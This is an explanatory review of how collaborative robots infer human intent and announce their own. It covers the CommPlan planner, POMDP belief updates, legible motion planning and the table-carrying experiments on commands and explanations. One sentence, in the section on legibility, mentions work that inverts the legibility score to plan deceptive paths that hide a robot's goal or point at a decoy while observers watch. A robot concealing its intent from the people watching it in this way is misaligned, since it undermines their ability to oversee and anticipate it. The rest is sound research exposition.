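# Robots that ask about human intent and announce their own during collaboration

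## What it means for a robot to ask about intent and announce its own

In human-robot collaboration, a person and a robot work on a shared task in the same space at the same time. Each has to fit its movements around the other's, but neither can see what the other is planning. They make up for this through intent communication, in which the robot finds out what the person means to do and lets the person know what it will do.

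Unhelkar, Li and Shah (2020), in *Decision-Making for Bidirectional Communication in Sequential Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks*, tested a planner called CommPlan in a shared kitchen where a person makes sandwiches and a robot arm pours juice. The cups stand at the same stations where the person cooks and wraps, and the person and robot cannot use a station at the same time. For example, the person might be collecting ingredients at the pantry to take to either station 1 or station 2, while the robot is about to fill the cup at station 1.

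The robot could ask "Where are you going?" It would learn from the answer which cup to leave for later, but asking would interrupt the person and add a short wait. It could announce that it is going to pour at station 1. The person can then pick station 2, but the robot has learned nothing about the person's plan and should do what it announced. It could request the next sandwich at station 2, which avoids a conflict if the person agrees but takes away their choice. It could also say nothing, which causes no problem if the person was already heading for station 2. Otherwise, one of them has to wait, or the arm and the person meet at the same counter.

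These options correspond to message types that Unhelkar and colleagues define. An *inform* message states the robot's intent, an *ask* message queries the person's, and a *command* is any prompt for the person to act, from an order to a polite suggestion. The remaining type, *answer*, is the robot's reply to a question from the person. CommPlan does not deliberate over answers, because its designers assume that a collaborating robot should simply reply when asked a question.

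### Levels of intent

The question "Where are you going?" can be truthfully answered with "To station 2", "To make a sandwich" or "I'm getting four lunches ready", and each answer states an intent. In *Decisional issues during Human-Robot Joint Action*, a doctoral thesis from Toulouse, Devin (2017) follows the psychologist Michael Tomasello and his colleagues in distinguishing goals from intentions. A goal is a state that somebody wants, such as an open box. An intention is the goal plus the means they have committed to, such as opening the box with a key. Devin also adopts the philosopher Elisabeth Pacherie's three levels of intention. A distal intention sets a goal and a plan for reaching it, a proximal intention fits the plan to the current situation, and a motor intention controls the physical movement.

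*Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (Li, Chiossi and colleagues, 2025) uses levels similar to Pacherie's for autonomous machines in general: strategic intent (long-term goals), tactical (short sequences of steps) and operational (the immediate action). The levels do not match exactly, since Pacherie puts the whole plan at the top. In the kitchen, the useful level is somewhere in the middle, because whether the person and the robot get in each other's way depends on which station the person will use next. The goal of having lunch is too general to predict the station, and the exact path of the person's hand comes too late to help the robot choose a cup.

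### Messages, movements and who informs whom

People and robots can also reveal their intent without sending a message. A person walking towards station 1 shows where they are going, whether or not they mean to. A robot can deliberately signal its goal through gaze or through legible motion, which is movement shaped so that an observer can infer the goal early. These signals are implicit because the observer has to work out what they mean, while speech, text and a light with an agreed meaning are explicit.

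*How to Communicate Robot Motion Intent* (Pascher, Schneegass and colleagues, 2023) reviews 77 papers on robots that signal to people and sorts the signals by content. Most concern the robot's coming motion. Others call for attention, report the robot's state or give an instruction. In one experiment the review describes, a humanoid robot reached into a bin that a person was also using. It signalled where it would reach implicitly through its movement, explicitly through a display of the next bin's number, or in both ways. Using both cues worked better than using either alone.

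All 77 papers concern one-way communication from robot to person, because the reviewers excluded 305 others that conveyed the *person's* intent to the robot. This split shows how the field divides its work. Even among the 77, the person is more often an observer who supervises the robot (47 papers) than a collaborator on the same task (18 papers). Two-way intent communication combines the two directions, with the robot both obtaining the person's intent and conveying its own.

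In *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements*, Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues (2026) collected 361 requirements for human-robot teams from standards, regulations and research papers. They describe sharing status information as primarily one-way, and control and coordination as a two-way negotiation. The human still sets the limits in that negotiation, and the robot works within them. A mixed-initiative arrangement is looser because either partner may open an exchange, propose, accept or refuse.

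A message can also fail even after it reaches its listener. Devin draws on the psychologist Herbert Clark, who used *grounding* for the process by which speaker and listener both come to believe that a message has been understood well enough for their current purpose. The listener can help establish that belief by saying "OK" or by visibly turning towards station 2. Roboticists also use *grounding* to mean linking a phrase like "station 1" to what the robot's sensors report. Unhelkar and colleagues avoid this second problem by assuming a small, fixed vocabulary with meanings defined by hand, which removes much of the difficulty of real speech.

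### Why a robot should not say everything

A robot that announced every movement might prevent clashes, but it would also take up people's limited attention, most of which they need for the task. Unhelkar and colleagues point to research on human teams in which too much communication hurts both performance and trust. A robot that waits for an answer to a question also loses time it could spend on the task, such as pouring juice. An announcement doesn't help if it arrives after the person has put the bread down.

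Li and colleagues also compare the channels a robot can use. They note that people notice sound when they would miss a display, but that sound can be irritating or drowned out by noise, and that lights and gestures lose their effect in a cluttered room. They recommend fuller explanations during planning and short cues during execution, especially when time is tight.

Silence is still not a safe default. In Devin's example, a robot with a screwdriver and a person with a hammer are assembling a flat-pack table, and either could put the top on the legs. They don't need to discuss who uses the hammer, but if the robot never raises the question of who lifts the top, the person has to guess. The benefit of a message therefore depends on what the person already knows. *Learning Human Perception Dynamics for Informative Robot Communication* (2025) describes a navigation robot built on that idea,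 with a neural network that estimates how its operator's picture of the surroundings changes as the robot moves and communicates. In a study with ten people, working with this robot took significantly less communication than steering by remote control or having the robot follow instructions.

### Choosing when the person's goal is hidden

To decide whether a message is worth sending, a planner needs a model of what happens next. CommPlan and many other systems start from the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of step-by-step choice with four main parts. In the kitchen, the *state* records where the person stands, how the arm is positioned and which cups are full. The *actions* are what the robot can do. *Transition probabilities* give the chance of each next state, given the present state and action. *Rewards* score each step, with a small penalty for every moment the meal is unfinished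 and a large one for a collision. "Markov" means that the present state holds everything relevant to the next one, so the planner needs no record of what came before.

Solving an MDP means finding a policy, a rule that picks an action for every state, with the highest expected total reward:

R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

Here R₀ is the reward at the first step, R₁ is the reward at the second, and so on. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, and values below 1 make later rewards count for less.

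In an MDP, the robot can observe the whole state. A camera can locate the person, but no sensor can detect which station they have in mind. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), part of the state can be hidden. The robot then acts on a *belief*, which here means only a list of probabilities, one for each possibility. It updates the belief after each observation using Bayes' rule. It multiplies the old probability of each goal by the chance of seeing that observation if the goal were correct, then rescales the results so they add up to one.

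Take two goals, station 1 and station 2, each with probability 0.5. The person takes a step to the left, towards station 1. Suppose that people bound for station 1 make such a step 80% of the time, and people bound for station 2 make it 30% of the time, perhaps to get round a chair. Then:

P(station 1 | step) = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.40 / 0.55 ≈ 0.73

A second step to the left, with the same likelihoods, raises the probability of station 1 from 0.73 to about 0.88. If the robot instead asks after the first step and hears "station 1", the probability rises from 0.73 to 0.96, assuming it hears the right station nine times in ten. The robot uses the same calculation whether it watches or asks, but asking is faster and takes more effort.

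The result is only as accurate as the 80% and 30% figures, which somebody has to estimate from data or choose by judgement. People also change their minds, so a fuller model includes the chance that the goal shifts between steps and applies it before each update.

In a POMDP, a question is an action that gives the robot an observation but does not directly advance the task. An announcement or a request instead changes what the person is likely to do.

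### Three earlier approaches

Systems that both recognize and state intentions predate this probabilistic treatment. Rich and Sidner (2007), in *Generating, Recognizing and Communicating Intentions in Human-Computer Collaboration*, describe Collagen, a toolkit that they and others used to build more than a dozen prototype agents, some with physical bodies. Collagen uses a single plan tree to generate, recognize and communicate intentions. Each node is an act by the agent, the user or both, and an utterance counts as an act. "Recipes" give ways to break an act into steps.

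Collagen generates an intention by applying a recipe and adding the resulting steps to the tree. If one of those steps is for the user to do, the user may not know about it yet. Collagen recognises an intention by looking for recipes that would connect the user's act to the existing tree. When several explanations fit, it waits for more evidence, and it typically asks a question once the number of ambiguous acts passes a set limit. It communicates an intention by making a proposal, worded according to who will act: "Let's do A", "I'm going to do A" or "Please do A". Unhelkar and colleagues would call the last two inform and command.

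A proposal becomes a shared plan only when the other side accepts it, in words or by implication. This is close to Clark's concept of grounding. But Collagen's agents always adopted the user's goals, so they could not really negotiate. They asked a question when the number of ambiguous acts reached a limit, regardless of how much the answer would help or how busy the user was.

The Australian roboticist Tobias Kaupp worked on that missing calculation. *Decision-theoretic human-robot communication* (Kaupp and Makarenko, 2008) describes a robot that queries its human operators according to the value of information, which is how much better its decision is likely to be with the answer than without it. *Probabilistic Human-Robot Information Fusion* (Kaupp, 2008) states the rule that a robot should query people only when the expected benefit of an observation exceeds the cost of obtaining it.

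In the kitchen example, suppose the robot has to wait ten seconds if it chooses the same station as the person, and doesn't have to wait if it chooses the other. At 50–50, its expected wait is five seconds. If one answer in ten comes through wrong, asking cuts the expected wait to one second, saving four. After the person's two steps to the left, the robot would go to station 2 without asking, with an expected wait of about 1.2 seconds, so the same question would save less than a quarter of a second. If an interruption is as bad for the person as a two-second wait, the robot should ask at the start but not after the two steps.

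Kaupp and Makarenko tested their system on a navigation task and found it better than conventional remote control on performance, operator workload and usability. Remote control is a fairly weak baseline because it keeps the operator busy throughout, so some of the gain may come from the robot driving itself rather than from how well it chooses questions. Kaupp's thesis concentrates on what people can tell robots, so it covers the asking half of the exchange. *Human-robot communication for collaborative decision making* (Kaupp, Makarenko and Durrant-Whyte, 2010) brought this probabilistic approach to a robotics journal.

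Sandra Devin and Rachid Alami focused on how a robot should inform its partner. Their 2016 paper *An implemented theory of mind to improve human-robot shared plans execution*, and Devin's later thesis, describe a robot that keeps two records of a shared plan. One lists the actions the robot takes to be finished, under way or possible next. The other holds its estimate of what the person believes about those actions. The robot speaks when the two differ in a way that affects the work. Before acting, it checks whether the person expects the action, and signals if they do not. If the person seems to think an action is possible when it is not, the robot explains what is missing. If someone who is free and engaged in the task fails to take their turn, the robot assumes its estimate was wrong and asks them to act.

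In Devin's main example, a person and a robot clear books off a table so that the robot can sweep it, and then put the books back. The person removes one book and leaves the room. While they are away, the robot removes the last book and sweeps. When the person returns, they can see the book on the shelf, so the robot does not mention it. Sweeping leaves no visible trace, so the robot tells the person it has swept. Otherwise they would not know that it is time to put the books back.

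Devin ran 100 simulations in which the person left and came back at random moments. In the table task, the robot passed on an average of 0.94 pieces of information per run. A version that reported every action the person had missed averaged 2.14, and one that reported everything the robot did averaged 3.72. In a second task, an inventory of coloured objects, the figures were 0.41, 2.61 and 10. The robot communicated less than both alternatives, but simulated people cannot show whether real people would work better with it.

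### How researchers test these robots

Task reward, the total of rewards and penalties over a session, is the measure most closely tied to the robot's planner. It combines time and collisions into one score, using weights that the designers choose. A robot that optimises this reward has a built-in advantage when researchers use it to compare robots, so it helps to report simpler measures as well, such as completion time and the number of messages.

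Fluency, or how well the actions of person and robot mesh, is harder to measure. Researchers use idle time, the share of a session in which both are moving, or people's own reports. Two teams can finish in the same time even if the person in one of them stood idle for half the session. Some systems try to improve one of these measures directly. Chaski, which Devin describes among earlier work, chooses and schedules the robot's actions to keep the person's idle time low.

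Rating scales measure things that task times don't, such as whether people found the robot helpful or annoying. Devin wrote a new questionnaire for a user study with a real robot and used the answers to check that its items were consistent with one another. Consistency shows that the items measure something in common, but it takes further evidence to show that they measure good collaboration.

Another of Devin's simulations shows why such ratings matter. A robot and a simulated person built a stack of blocks, and either of them could do some of the steps. In one mode, the robot asked who should do such a step. In the other, it waited to see whether the person would start, and did the step itself if they did not. Both modes avoided every clash, but the robot spoke 1.2 times per run when it asked and never when it waited, so waiting did better on these two measures. However, the simulated person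 always acted promptly and could not get impatient. Devin expected real people to be more comfortable with a robot that asks when there is a decision to make than with one that hesitates for no visible reason.

In studies with real people, researchers often use a within-subjects design, in which every participant works with every version of the robot. People differ greatly in speed and patience, and comparing each person with themselves removes most of that variation. But people also improve with practice and get tired, so researchers have to vary the order of the versions between participants.

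Such studies are often small. The navigation study had ten participants, and the study by Unhelkar and colleagues had fifteen. The simplest test counts how many people did better with the new robot. If the robot made no difference, eight or more out of ten people would still do better with the same robot, old or new, about 11% of the time, and nine or more would about 2% of the time. By the usual 5% standard, then, a study of ten people can establish an effect with this test only if at least nine of them do better with the same robot. Tests that also use the size of each difference can do somewhat better, but they will still often miss a moderate benefit, so "no significant difference" in a group this small does not mean that the two robots are equally good. One short session also reveals little about a cook who has worked beside the same arm for a year and may no longer need the announcements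 that helped on the first day.

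## Intent shown by motion and commands given in speech: two experiments of 2018

A person and a robot can communicate intent to each other without speaking. In *Effects of Integrated Intent Recognition and Communication on Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chang, Gutierrez and colleagues (2018) had participants and a robot empty cups into two bins. The participant took a cup from the left or right of the bins, and the robot had to take one from the other side. The robot then poured its cup into one of the bins, and the participant had to use the same one. The robot therefore needed to anticipate the participant's choice of cup, and the participant the robot's choice of bin.

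Participants wore a blue glove, and the robot tracked the direction in which it moved. Once that direction passed a threshold, the robot inferred that the person wanted the left or the right cup and reached for one on the opposite side. In a comparison condition, it waited until a cup had disappeared from the table. Chang and colleagues call these conditions intent recognition "present" and "absent", but the robot detected the person's choice in both, only sooner when recognition was present.

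The participant learned which bin the robot was heading for from the path of its arm, which either went straight there or followed a curve meant to reveal the goal early. Unlike a robot using CommPlan, this one never had to decide whether to communicate. It moved in the same style throughout a condition, so the experiment tests whether communication helps but not when it is worthwhile.

### How a path gives away its goal

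A direct path is often ambiguous. If two bins stand side by side, an arm moving straight toward the left one also gets closer to the right one for most of the way. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, distinguish two properties that roboticists had tended to treat as one. Motion is *predictable* if it matches what someone who already knows the goal would expect, which usually means a direct path. *Legible* motion reveals the goal early and may need a detour to do so.

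Chang and colleagues planned the curved paths with Dragan and Srinivasa's legibility score:

Legibility(ξ) = ∫ P(G | ξ up to t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

Here ξ is the path, G is the robot's true goal and f(t) is the weight given to each moment t. P(G | ξ up to t) is the probability an observer who has seen the path so far would assign to the true goal. The score is a weighted average of that probability over the whole movement, so it lies between 0 and 1.

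To compute the probability, the robot needs a model of the observer. Dragan and Srinivasa assume that people expect efficient movement, and that they find a path exponentially less likely the more it costs. For each possible goal g, this gives

P(g | ξ up to t) ∝ P(g) × exp(V(start, g) − V(now, g))

where V(x, g) is the cost of the cheapest route from point x to goal g, and P(g) is the probability of g before the robot moves. The full formula also contains the cost of the path so far, but that is the same for every goal and drops out when the probabilities are made to add up to one. What remains is progress: a goal becomes more probable the more the movement has shortened the way to it.

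Suppose the cost is the length of the path, as in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026), measured in units of 10 cm. Two bins each stand 60 cm from the gripper, and both are equally likely. After moving 20 cm straight towards the left bin, the gripper is 40 cm from it and perhaps 44 cm from the right one. It has made 2.0 units of progress towards the left bin and 1.6 towards the right, so the probability of the left bin is e^2.0 / (e^2.0 + e^1.6) ≈ 0.60. If it had swung out to the left over the same 20 cm, it might be 46 cm from the left bin and 55 cm from the right. It would then have made only 1.4 units of progress towards the left bin, but just 0.5 towards the right, so the probability of the left bin would be higher, about 0.71. The full path would be at least 6 cm longer.

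The weight determines how much such an early gain counts. Chang and colleagues set f(t) = T − t, where T is the duration of the movement, so the weight falls steadily to zero. The first quarter of the movement carries about 44% of the total weight and the last quarter about 6%. *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015) explains that information matters most at the beginning, when the person could still use it to get started, because any path makes the goal clear near the end.

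With equal weights, a path that leaves the observer at 50–50 until halfway and then makes the goal certain would score 0.75, while one that makes it certain after a quarter of the time would score 0.875. With weights of T − t, the scores would be about 0.63 and 0.78, so revealing the goal earlier would raise the score by more.

The planner starts from a straight line and repeatedly adjusts it to raise the score. This bends the path away from the other goals without any programmed rule about exaggeration. Dragan and Srinivasa show that with two goals the score can keep rising as the path becomes arbitrarily strange, because the observer model only compares the two goals and leaves out the possibility that the robot is malfunctioning. They therefore cap the cost of the path. In a test with 297 usable responses, people identified the goal better as the cap rose from zero to 40, but no better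 beyond that. In a follow-up with 90 people, those who saw the path with a cap of 320 were less confident about the goal than those who saw the path with a cap of 40, and more inclined to think the robot was heading for neither object.

The model also depends on knowing what people expect of a particular robot. In an earlier study of 432 people recruited online, viewers identified the goal sooner from a legible path than from a predictable one, but the type of path explained only about 2% of the variation in their scores. For HERB, a two-armed mobile robot, viewers did not find the straight path more predictable. When Dragan and Srinivasa asked five more people how HERB would reach for the bottle, they got five different answers, including a grasp from above.

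Researchers still use the score to make robots clearer, but *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) also reverses it to plan paths that hide the goal or point at a decoy while some observers are watching.

### What the cup experiment found

Eighteen university students each worked with all four combinations of early or late recognition and legible or predictable motion, in a 2×2 within-subjects design. They completed four rounds per combination, and the order of the combinations varied between participants. The robot picked its bins at random so that nobody could learn a pattern. The two kinds of motion took almost the same time, 60.5 and 62.0 seconds, so speed is unlikely to explain any difference between them.

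When the robot's motion was legible, participants rated it higher for fluency (p < 0.05), contribution to the team (p < 0.05) and capability (p < 0.01), and found its intentions easier to read (p < 0.01). Early recognition had no significant overall effect on any of the scales. Its effect was closest to significance (p = 0.06) on the scale for whether the robot could tell what the person intended, where it should have been most obvious.

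The evidence on timing was weaker. Participants tended to start moving towards the right bin sooner with legible motion, but the effect was not significant at the usual 5% level (p < 0.09). Dragan, Bauman and colleagues had found a much clearer effect in a similar study, also with 18 people, in which a robot fetched cups for tea orders and the participant had to gather the matching ingredients. Legible motion cut the time people needed to identify the cup by 33% compared with predictable motion, but only when the cups stood close together. When they were far apart, the straight path was already clear enough. Even with the cups close together, the whole task did not get significantly faster, partly because some people who had guessed correctly looked back at the robot to make sure.

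Chang and colleagues also noticed that many participants timed their pouring to coincide with the robot's rather than trying to finish quickly. This makes concurrent motion, the share of the task in which both partners are moving, a sensible measure of how well they coordinated. On this measure, the two abilities interacted significantly (p < 0.01), which means that the effect of one depended on whether the other was present.

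The pattern suggests that the two abilities partly offset each other rather than reinforce each other. Concurrent motion was lowest when the robot had neither ability and highest when it had just one (early recognition with a straight path, or late recognition with a legible path). The robot with both fell in between. Chang and colleagues suggest that people find it easier to coordinate with a robot that is consistently quick or consistently slow than with one that starts early and then takes a roundabout path. That is a guess, but it fits the numbers. They conclude that researchers should study the two abilities together, which seems right, but it doesn't follow that designers should always combine them.

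The votes were more favorable to the combination. Asked whether one of the four programs had performed significantly better, 14 of the 18 participants said yes. Of these, seven (50%) chose the robot with both abilities, four (28%) chose legible motion alone, two (14%) chose early recognition alone and one (7%) chose the baseline. Eleven of the 14 therefore preferred a program with legible motion. If the type of motion made no difference, a split at least that uneven, in either direction, would happen about 6% of the time. Nine preferred a program with early recognition, and the corresponding figure for that split is about 42%. The most relevant comparison for combining the two abilities is between the seven votes for both and the four for legible motion alone, and chance alone would produce a gap at least this large more than half the time.

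The experiment also offered few ways to measure the benefit of early recognition, which is that the robot can reach for its own cup sooner. Chang and colleagues began timing how fast people identified the bin only once the robot was moving towards it, after any such head start. They did not compare total task times, which would show a head start most clearly. However, they excluded data in which the participant had to reach more than twice before the robot detected the movement, so these weak effects come from recognition when it was working. A robot that often missed the first reach would presumably do worse.

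Chang, in a later summary of the project, writes that integrating the two abilities "significantly enhances human-robot collaboration". The statistics support a narrower claim. Legible motion improved how people saw the robot, and early recognition may have improved it further, but a study of 18 people could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The preference for the combined robot is a good reason to run a larger experiment on a task where the robot's head start matters.

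### A robot that can push, command or explain

A robot's path can show which bin it is heading for, but not why. *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration*, by Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues (2018), deals with a case where the reason matters. A person and the robot HERB have to carry a table out of a room, and they can turn it so that the robot faces either toward the door or away from it. Facing the door is better because the robot's forward-facing sensor can then detect the exit, but a newcomer would not know this. If they try to turn the table in opposite directions, it does not move.

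*Formalizing Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation* (Nikolaidis, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2016) had already tested a robot that always insisted on its own way of doing the same task. Everyone ended up doing it the robot's way, because there was no other way to finish, but they trusted the robot less than one that gave in to stubborn partners (p = 0.048). A robot therefore has to find out whom it can persuade, and stop pushing the others.

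The robot's model of the person has two *modes*, one for each direction of turning the table. At each step, the person follows one mode and sees which one the robot is following. If the two differ, the person may switch to the robot's mode at the next step. The person's *adaptability*, α, is the probability that they switch after the robot has pushed the other way. The 2018 study added *compliance*, c, the probability that they switch after a spoken command such as "Let's rotate the table clockwise". The model needs both numbers because a person may resist a push from a machine and still do what it asks.

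The robot can see neither number, but it can see everything else that matters, including the position of the table, the recent moves and whether it has just spoken. Such a model is a mixed-observability Markov decision process (MOMDP), a POMDP in which the planner treats the visible and hidden parts of the state separately to save computation. The robot allows five values for each hidden number (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1) and keeps a belief over them. If the person resists a push, it updates that belief by the rule

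new P(α) ∝ (1 − α) × old P(α)

and if they give way, it multiplies by α instead. After a command, the same rule applies to c.

Suppose the robot begins with all five values of α equally likely, so that it expects a push to work half the time. If the person resists once, the probabilities become 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, and the expected chance of success falls to 25%. A second refusal lowers it to about 17%. If the robot's starting beliefs about α and c are separate, these refusals don't change its estimate of compliance, so a command may still be worth trying.

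Whether to try depends on the rewards. Nikolaidis and colleagues gave 20 points for finishing with the robot facing the door, 15 for the other way round and nothing for anything else, with a discount factor of 0.9 per step. The better finish is then worth a delay of two steps (20 × 0.9² = 16.2) but not three (14.6). If a command costs one step whether or not the person obeys, and the robot gives in after a refusal, speaking pays when

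0.9 × (20c + 15(1 − c)) > 15

which works out as a compliance above one third. There is no separate communication cost in this reward, so a message costs only the time it takes. Trust does not appear in it either. The robot gives in to a stubborn partner because holding out would leave the table where it is, and Nikolaidis and colleagues expected trust to benefit as a side effect.

To replace the flat starting beliefs, the researchers first ran the task with other participants and counted how often each person switched after a push or after a command. Most people switched as soon as the robot spoke, so the robot's new starting beliefs gave commands a higher chance of working than pushes.

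A second kind of message was meant to change the person's state of mind rather than request a particular movement. The robot said, "I think I know the best way of doing the task." Nikolaidis and colleagues call this a *state-conveying action* and model it as something that can raise α itself, making the next push more likely to succeed. To measure the rise, they had people do the task first with a silent robot and then with one that began with this sentence. Most became highly adaptable, though some who had refused to adapt before still refused. No group did a second round without hearing the sentence, so some of the improvement may have come from practice, and the planner's estimate of the sentence's effect may have been too high.

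### Commands, claims and reasons compared

For the main experiment, Nikolaidis and colleagues recruited 200 people online. They excluded people who already preferred the robot's direction and anyone whose responses were incomplete or inattentive, which left 151. Each participant worked with only one version of the robot, clicking buttons to turn the table and watching videos of the result. The instructions made the worse direction look closer so that participants would initially disagree with the robot. Two later groups of 52 people each tested different wordings of the state-conveying message.

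| What the robot could do besides push | People who adapted |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% |
| Say "I think I know the best way of doing the task" | 79% |
| Say "I know the best way of doing the task" | 90% |
| Say "I need to be able to see the door with my forward-facing camera" | 94% |
| Give a command, such as "Let's rotate the table clockwise" | 100% |

The command did significantly better than silence (p < 0.001) and better than "I think I know the best way" (p = 0.003), which did not differ significantly from silence. Dropping "I think" brought no significant improvement, but giving the actual reason did (p = 0.024).

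Participants also rated the robot's trustworthiness on a five-point scale. Nikolaidis and colleagues tested whether average ratings were equivalent, meaning within half a point of each other. The test showed equivalence between the robot that gave commands and the silent one. It did not show this for the robot that said "I think I know the best way", and they conclude that this robot failed to retain people's trust. That conclusion is stronger than the test allows, because failing to show that two ratings are equivalent does not show that one is lower. The result for commands also needs caution, because anyone who gave way after the first push never heard the robot speak, and in the silent condition most people gave way eventually. The average rating for the commanding robot therefore mixes people who heard a command with people who did not, and could hide some annoyance among those who heard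 one.

The command worked much better than the claim to know best, perhaps because it made clear that the robot was pushing deliberately. Telling people which way to turn can't be the only reason, since there were two directions and the robot was already pushing in one of them. But a table that will not move could also mean that the robot is broken, and a spoken request makes that less likely. Consistent with this, people who had heard a command said things like "HERB wanted to go to the other direction", and several suggested good reasons for the robot's choice, such as that it wanted to see the doorway.

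The claim to know best had the opposite effect on some people, one of whom wrote "he thinks that he knows better than me". Nikolaidis and colleagues point out that participants had no way to check the claim. They contrast it with an earlier driving study, in which messages that gave a reason ("There is an obstacle ahead") worked better than messages about what the car was doing. A driver can see whether there is an obstacle. They also suggest that the robot's sentence may have seemed rude, or that the robot lacked the authority to say it convincingly.

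The result for the camera sentence suggests that people objected to the lack of a reason more than to hearing about the robot's state. Unlike the claim to know best, the camera sentence gives people a reason they can judge for themselves, and one participant reported changing their mind on learning about the camera. The remaining gap between 94% and 100% is too small to show that a good reason works less well than a command. Only about three people in the camera group did not comply, and if three such people were assigned at random to two groups of equal size, all three would land in the camera group one time in eight. The two groups also took part at different times, and no robot in the experiment could both give a command and explain it.

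The comparison also lacks an ordinary inform message, such as "I'm going to turn the table clockwise". None of the three state-conveying sentences describes what the robot will do. The experiment shows that commands worked better than a vague claim about knowledge, but not whether they would work better than a plain statement of intent, which might make it just as clear whether the push was deliberate.

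The perfect score for commands is probably due in part to the setting. Participants earned 50 cents, had no stake in which way the table moved and could finish sooner by agreeing. People carrying a real table with a wall behind them might be less willing to comply.

### What the robot cannot learn without asking

This robot learns about its partner by provoking disagreements, which is slow and rather rude. It learns something about α or c from each refusal, but the table stays still for that step. Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa (2017), in *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks*, describe this as a balance between gathering information and completing the task. They also found that people who would not adapt at the table were less likely to adapt when passing a robot in a corridor, so what the robot learns this way may be partly a lasting trait of the person.

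Asking "Which way do you want to turn?" would save one stalled step at best, since the person's first move gives the answer. Asking "Why that way?" could help far more, because the robot could state its own reason but had no way to find out the person's. One participant in the camera group explained, "I preferred to go forward", which conflicted with the robot's need to see the door.

The robot could not have used the answer either, because the rewards of 20 and 15 are fixed in advance. It treats its own direction as better from the start and is uncertain only about whether the person will go along with it. If the person had a bad back, or could see a box on the floor behind the robot, the person's direction might be better. The robot would still treat their resistance as low adaptability and try a command. Since most people obey commands, the person would usually end up following the robot's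 direction.

To benefit from asking a question, the planner would have to treat the value of each direction as uncertain and update it based on the person's answer. It would also need to estimate how likely people are to answer, which is one of the things CommPlan adds to the idea of compliance.

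## How CommPlan decides whether to ask, inform, command or stay silent

CommPlan chooses both messages and arm movements by predicting what each option would lead to and taking the one with the highest expected reward. Unhelkar and colleagues built these predictions from separate models of the task, the penalty for sending a message, how people act and how they reply to questions. They learned part of the model of the person from recordings and wrote the rest by hand. CommPlan combines the models into one POMDP, which the robot uses to choose a new action or message every 0.3 seconds.

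### The task and the six messages

The task model is the kitchen MDP with two agents. At every step the person and the robot each take an action, and the two actions determine the probability of each next state. The person can step left, right, up or down, or wait. The robot can move its arm or start a longer routine such as pouring.

The model places the person on a grid and has 39,816 states. The team has to prepare four meals, each a sandwich and a cup of juice. The person fetches ingredients from the pantry (location 5) and makes a sandwich at station 1 or 2. They must then wrap it at station 3 if they used station 1, or station 4 if they used station 2. The robot goes to location 6 for more juice.

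A planner could solve this MDP directly to produce the best joint plan for both partners, but the person would have to memorise the plan and carry it out in exact coordination with the robot. Unhelkar and colleagues reject this as unrealistic and as a limit on the person's autonomy. They leave the person free to choose, so the robot has to predict or influence those choices.

The designer also writes a list of sentences. An inform message has the form "I am going to do *action* at *landmark*", and a command has the form "Please make the next sandwich at *landmark*". The only question is "Where are you going?" The person can say only "I am going to *landmark*", either as an answer or unprompted.

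In the version that Unhelkar and colleagues built, these patterns produced six robot messages. The robot could request the next sandwich at either cooking station (1 or 2), announce that it was going to either wrapping station (3 or 4) or back to refill the juice, or ask its question. An announcement about station 1 would fit the pattern but was not among the six. The designers had therefore settled part of the choice between informing and commanding in advance, because no location had both a request and an announcement.

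This makes some sense because a person at the pantry can still choose where to make the sandwich, so a request can change what they do. Someone who has just made a sandwich at station 1 has to wrap it at station 3. If the robot announces that it is going there, that person can expect a wait but can't go elsewhere.

### Learning how people behave when the robot is silent

CommPlan predicts the person's behavior using the Agent Markov Model (AMM), which Unhelkar and Shah (2019) introduced in *Learning Models of Sequential Decision-Making with Partial Specification of Agent Behavior*. The model describes someone whose actions depend partly on what an observer can see and partly on a hidden mental state that changes over time. In the kitchen, the hidden state is the person's current subgoal, which is one of the four stations or the pantry.

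Two parts of the AMM have to come from data. One is the person's policy, π(a | s, x), the probability that they take action a when the visible situation is s and their subgoal is x. For example, someone at the pantry whose subgoal is station 1 will probably step towards station 1. The other is the subgoal model, T(x′ | x, s, a), the probability that their next subgoal is x′ given x, s and a. It describes, for example, how often people leave the pantry for station 1 rather than station 2.

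Unhelkar and colleagues recorded three people doing the task without communication. They used twelve recordings to train the model and three to test it, and labelled the subgoals by hand. They started without communication because researchers need a rule for when a robot talks before they can record people reacting to it, and a bad rule could damage people's trust in the robot.

Twelve recordings are not many, and another experiment suggests how a model like this can go wrong. Unhelkar (2020), in *Effective Information Sharing for Human-Robot Collaboration*, a doctoral thesis that also covers CommPlan, tested a silent robot that brought a missing ingredient to a person making sandwiches. Nine people worked with three versions of the robot, each with a different model of the person:

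| Source of the model | Average handovers completed |
|---|---|
| Written by hand | 2.2 |
| Learned from twelve fully labelled recordings | 1.4 |
| Learned with labels on a quarter of the recordings, plus hand-written knowledge of the task | 2.9 |

The mixed version completed significantly more handovers than either of the others. When the robot with the fully labelled model failed, it had misjudged the person's subgoal or recognised it too late to reach them. Unhelkar suggests that this model fitted its few recordings too closely and could not handle behaviour it had not seen. CommPlan's silent model also came from fully labelled recordings, so it may have the same weakness. But the kitchen is a different task, and in simulations of it the fully labelled model scored only somewhat worse than the rest.

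A single subgoal also captures little of a person's mental state. Unhelkar and colleagues mention that a designer could include other hidden states, such as attention, workload and beliefs. Canady, Unhelkar and colleagues (2022) later developed the Factorial Agent Markov Model, in which behaviour can depend on several hidden factors that each change over time.

### Adding the effect of messages by hand

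The recordings contain no messages, so the designer has to specify how people would react to one. The main reaction to specify is compliance, which CommPlan applies to announcements as well as commands and allows to vary with the situation.

A request to use station 2 only has an effect while the person is at the pantry, because they only have ingredients for the next sandwich there. The person then complies with a probability the designer sets. After an announcement, the person avoids choosing the robot's destination as their next subgoal, with a separately set probability. A question needs no compliance probability, because it should produce an answer without changing the person's movements.

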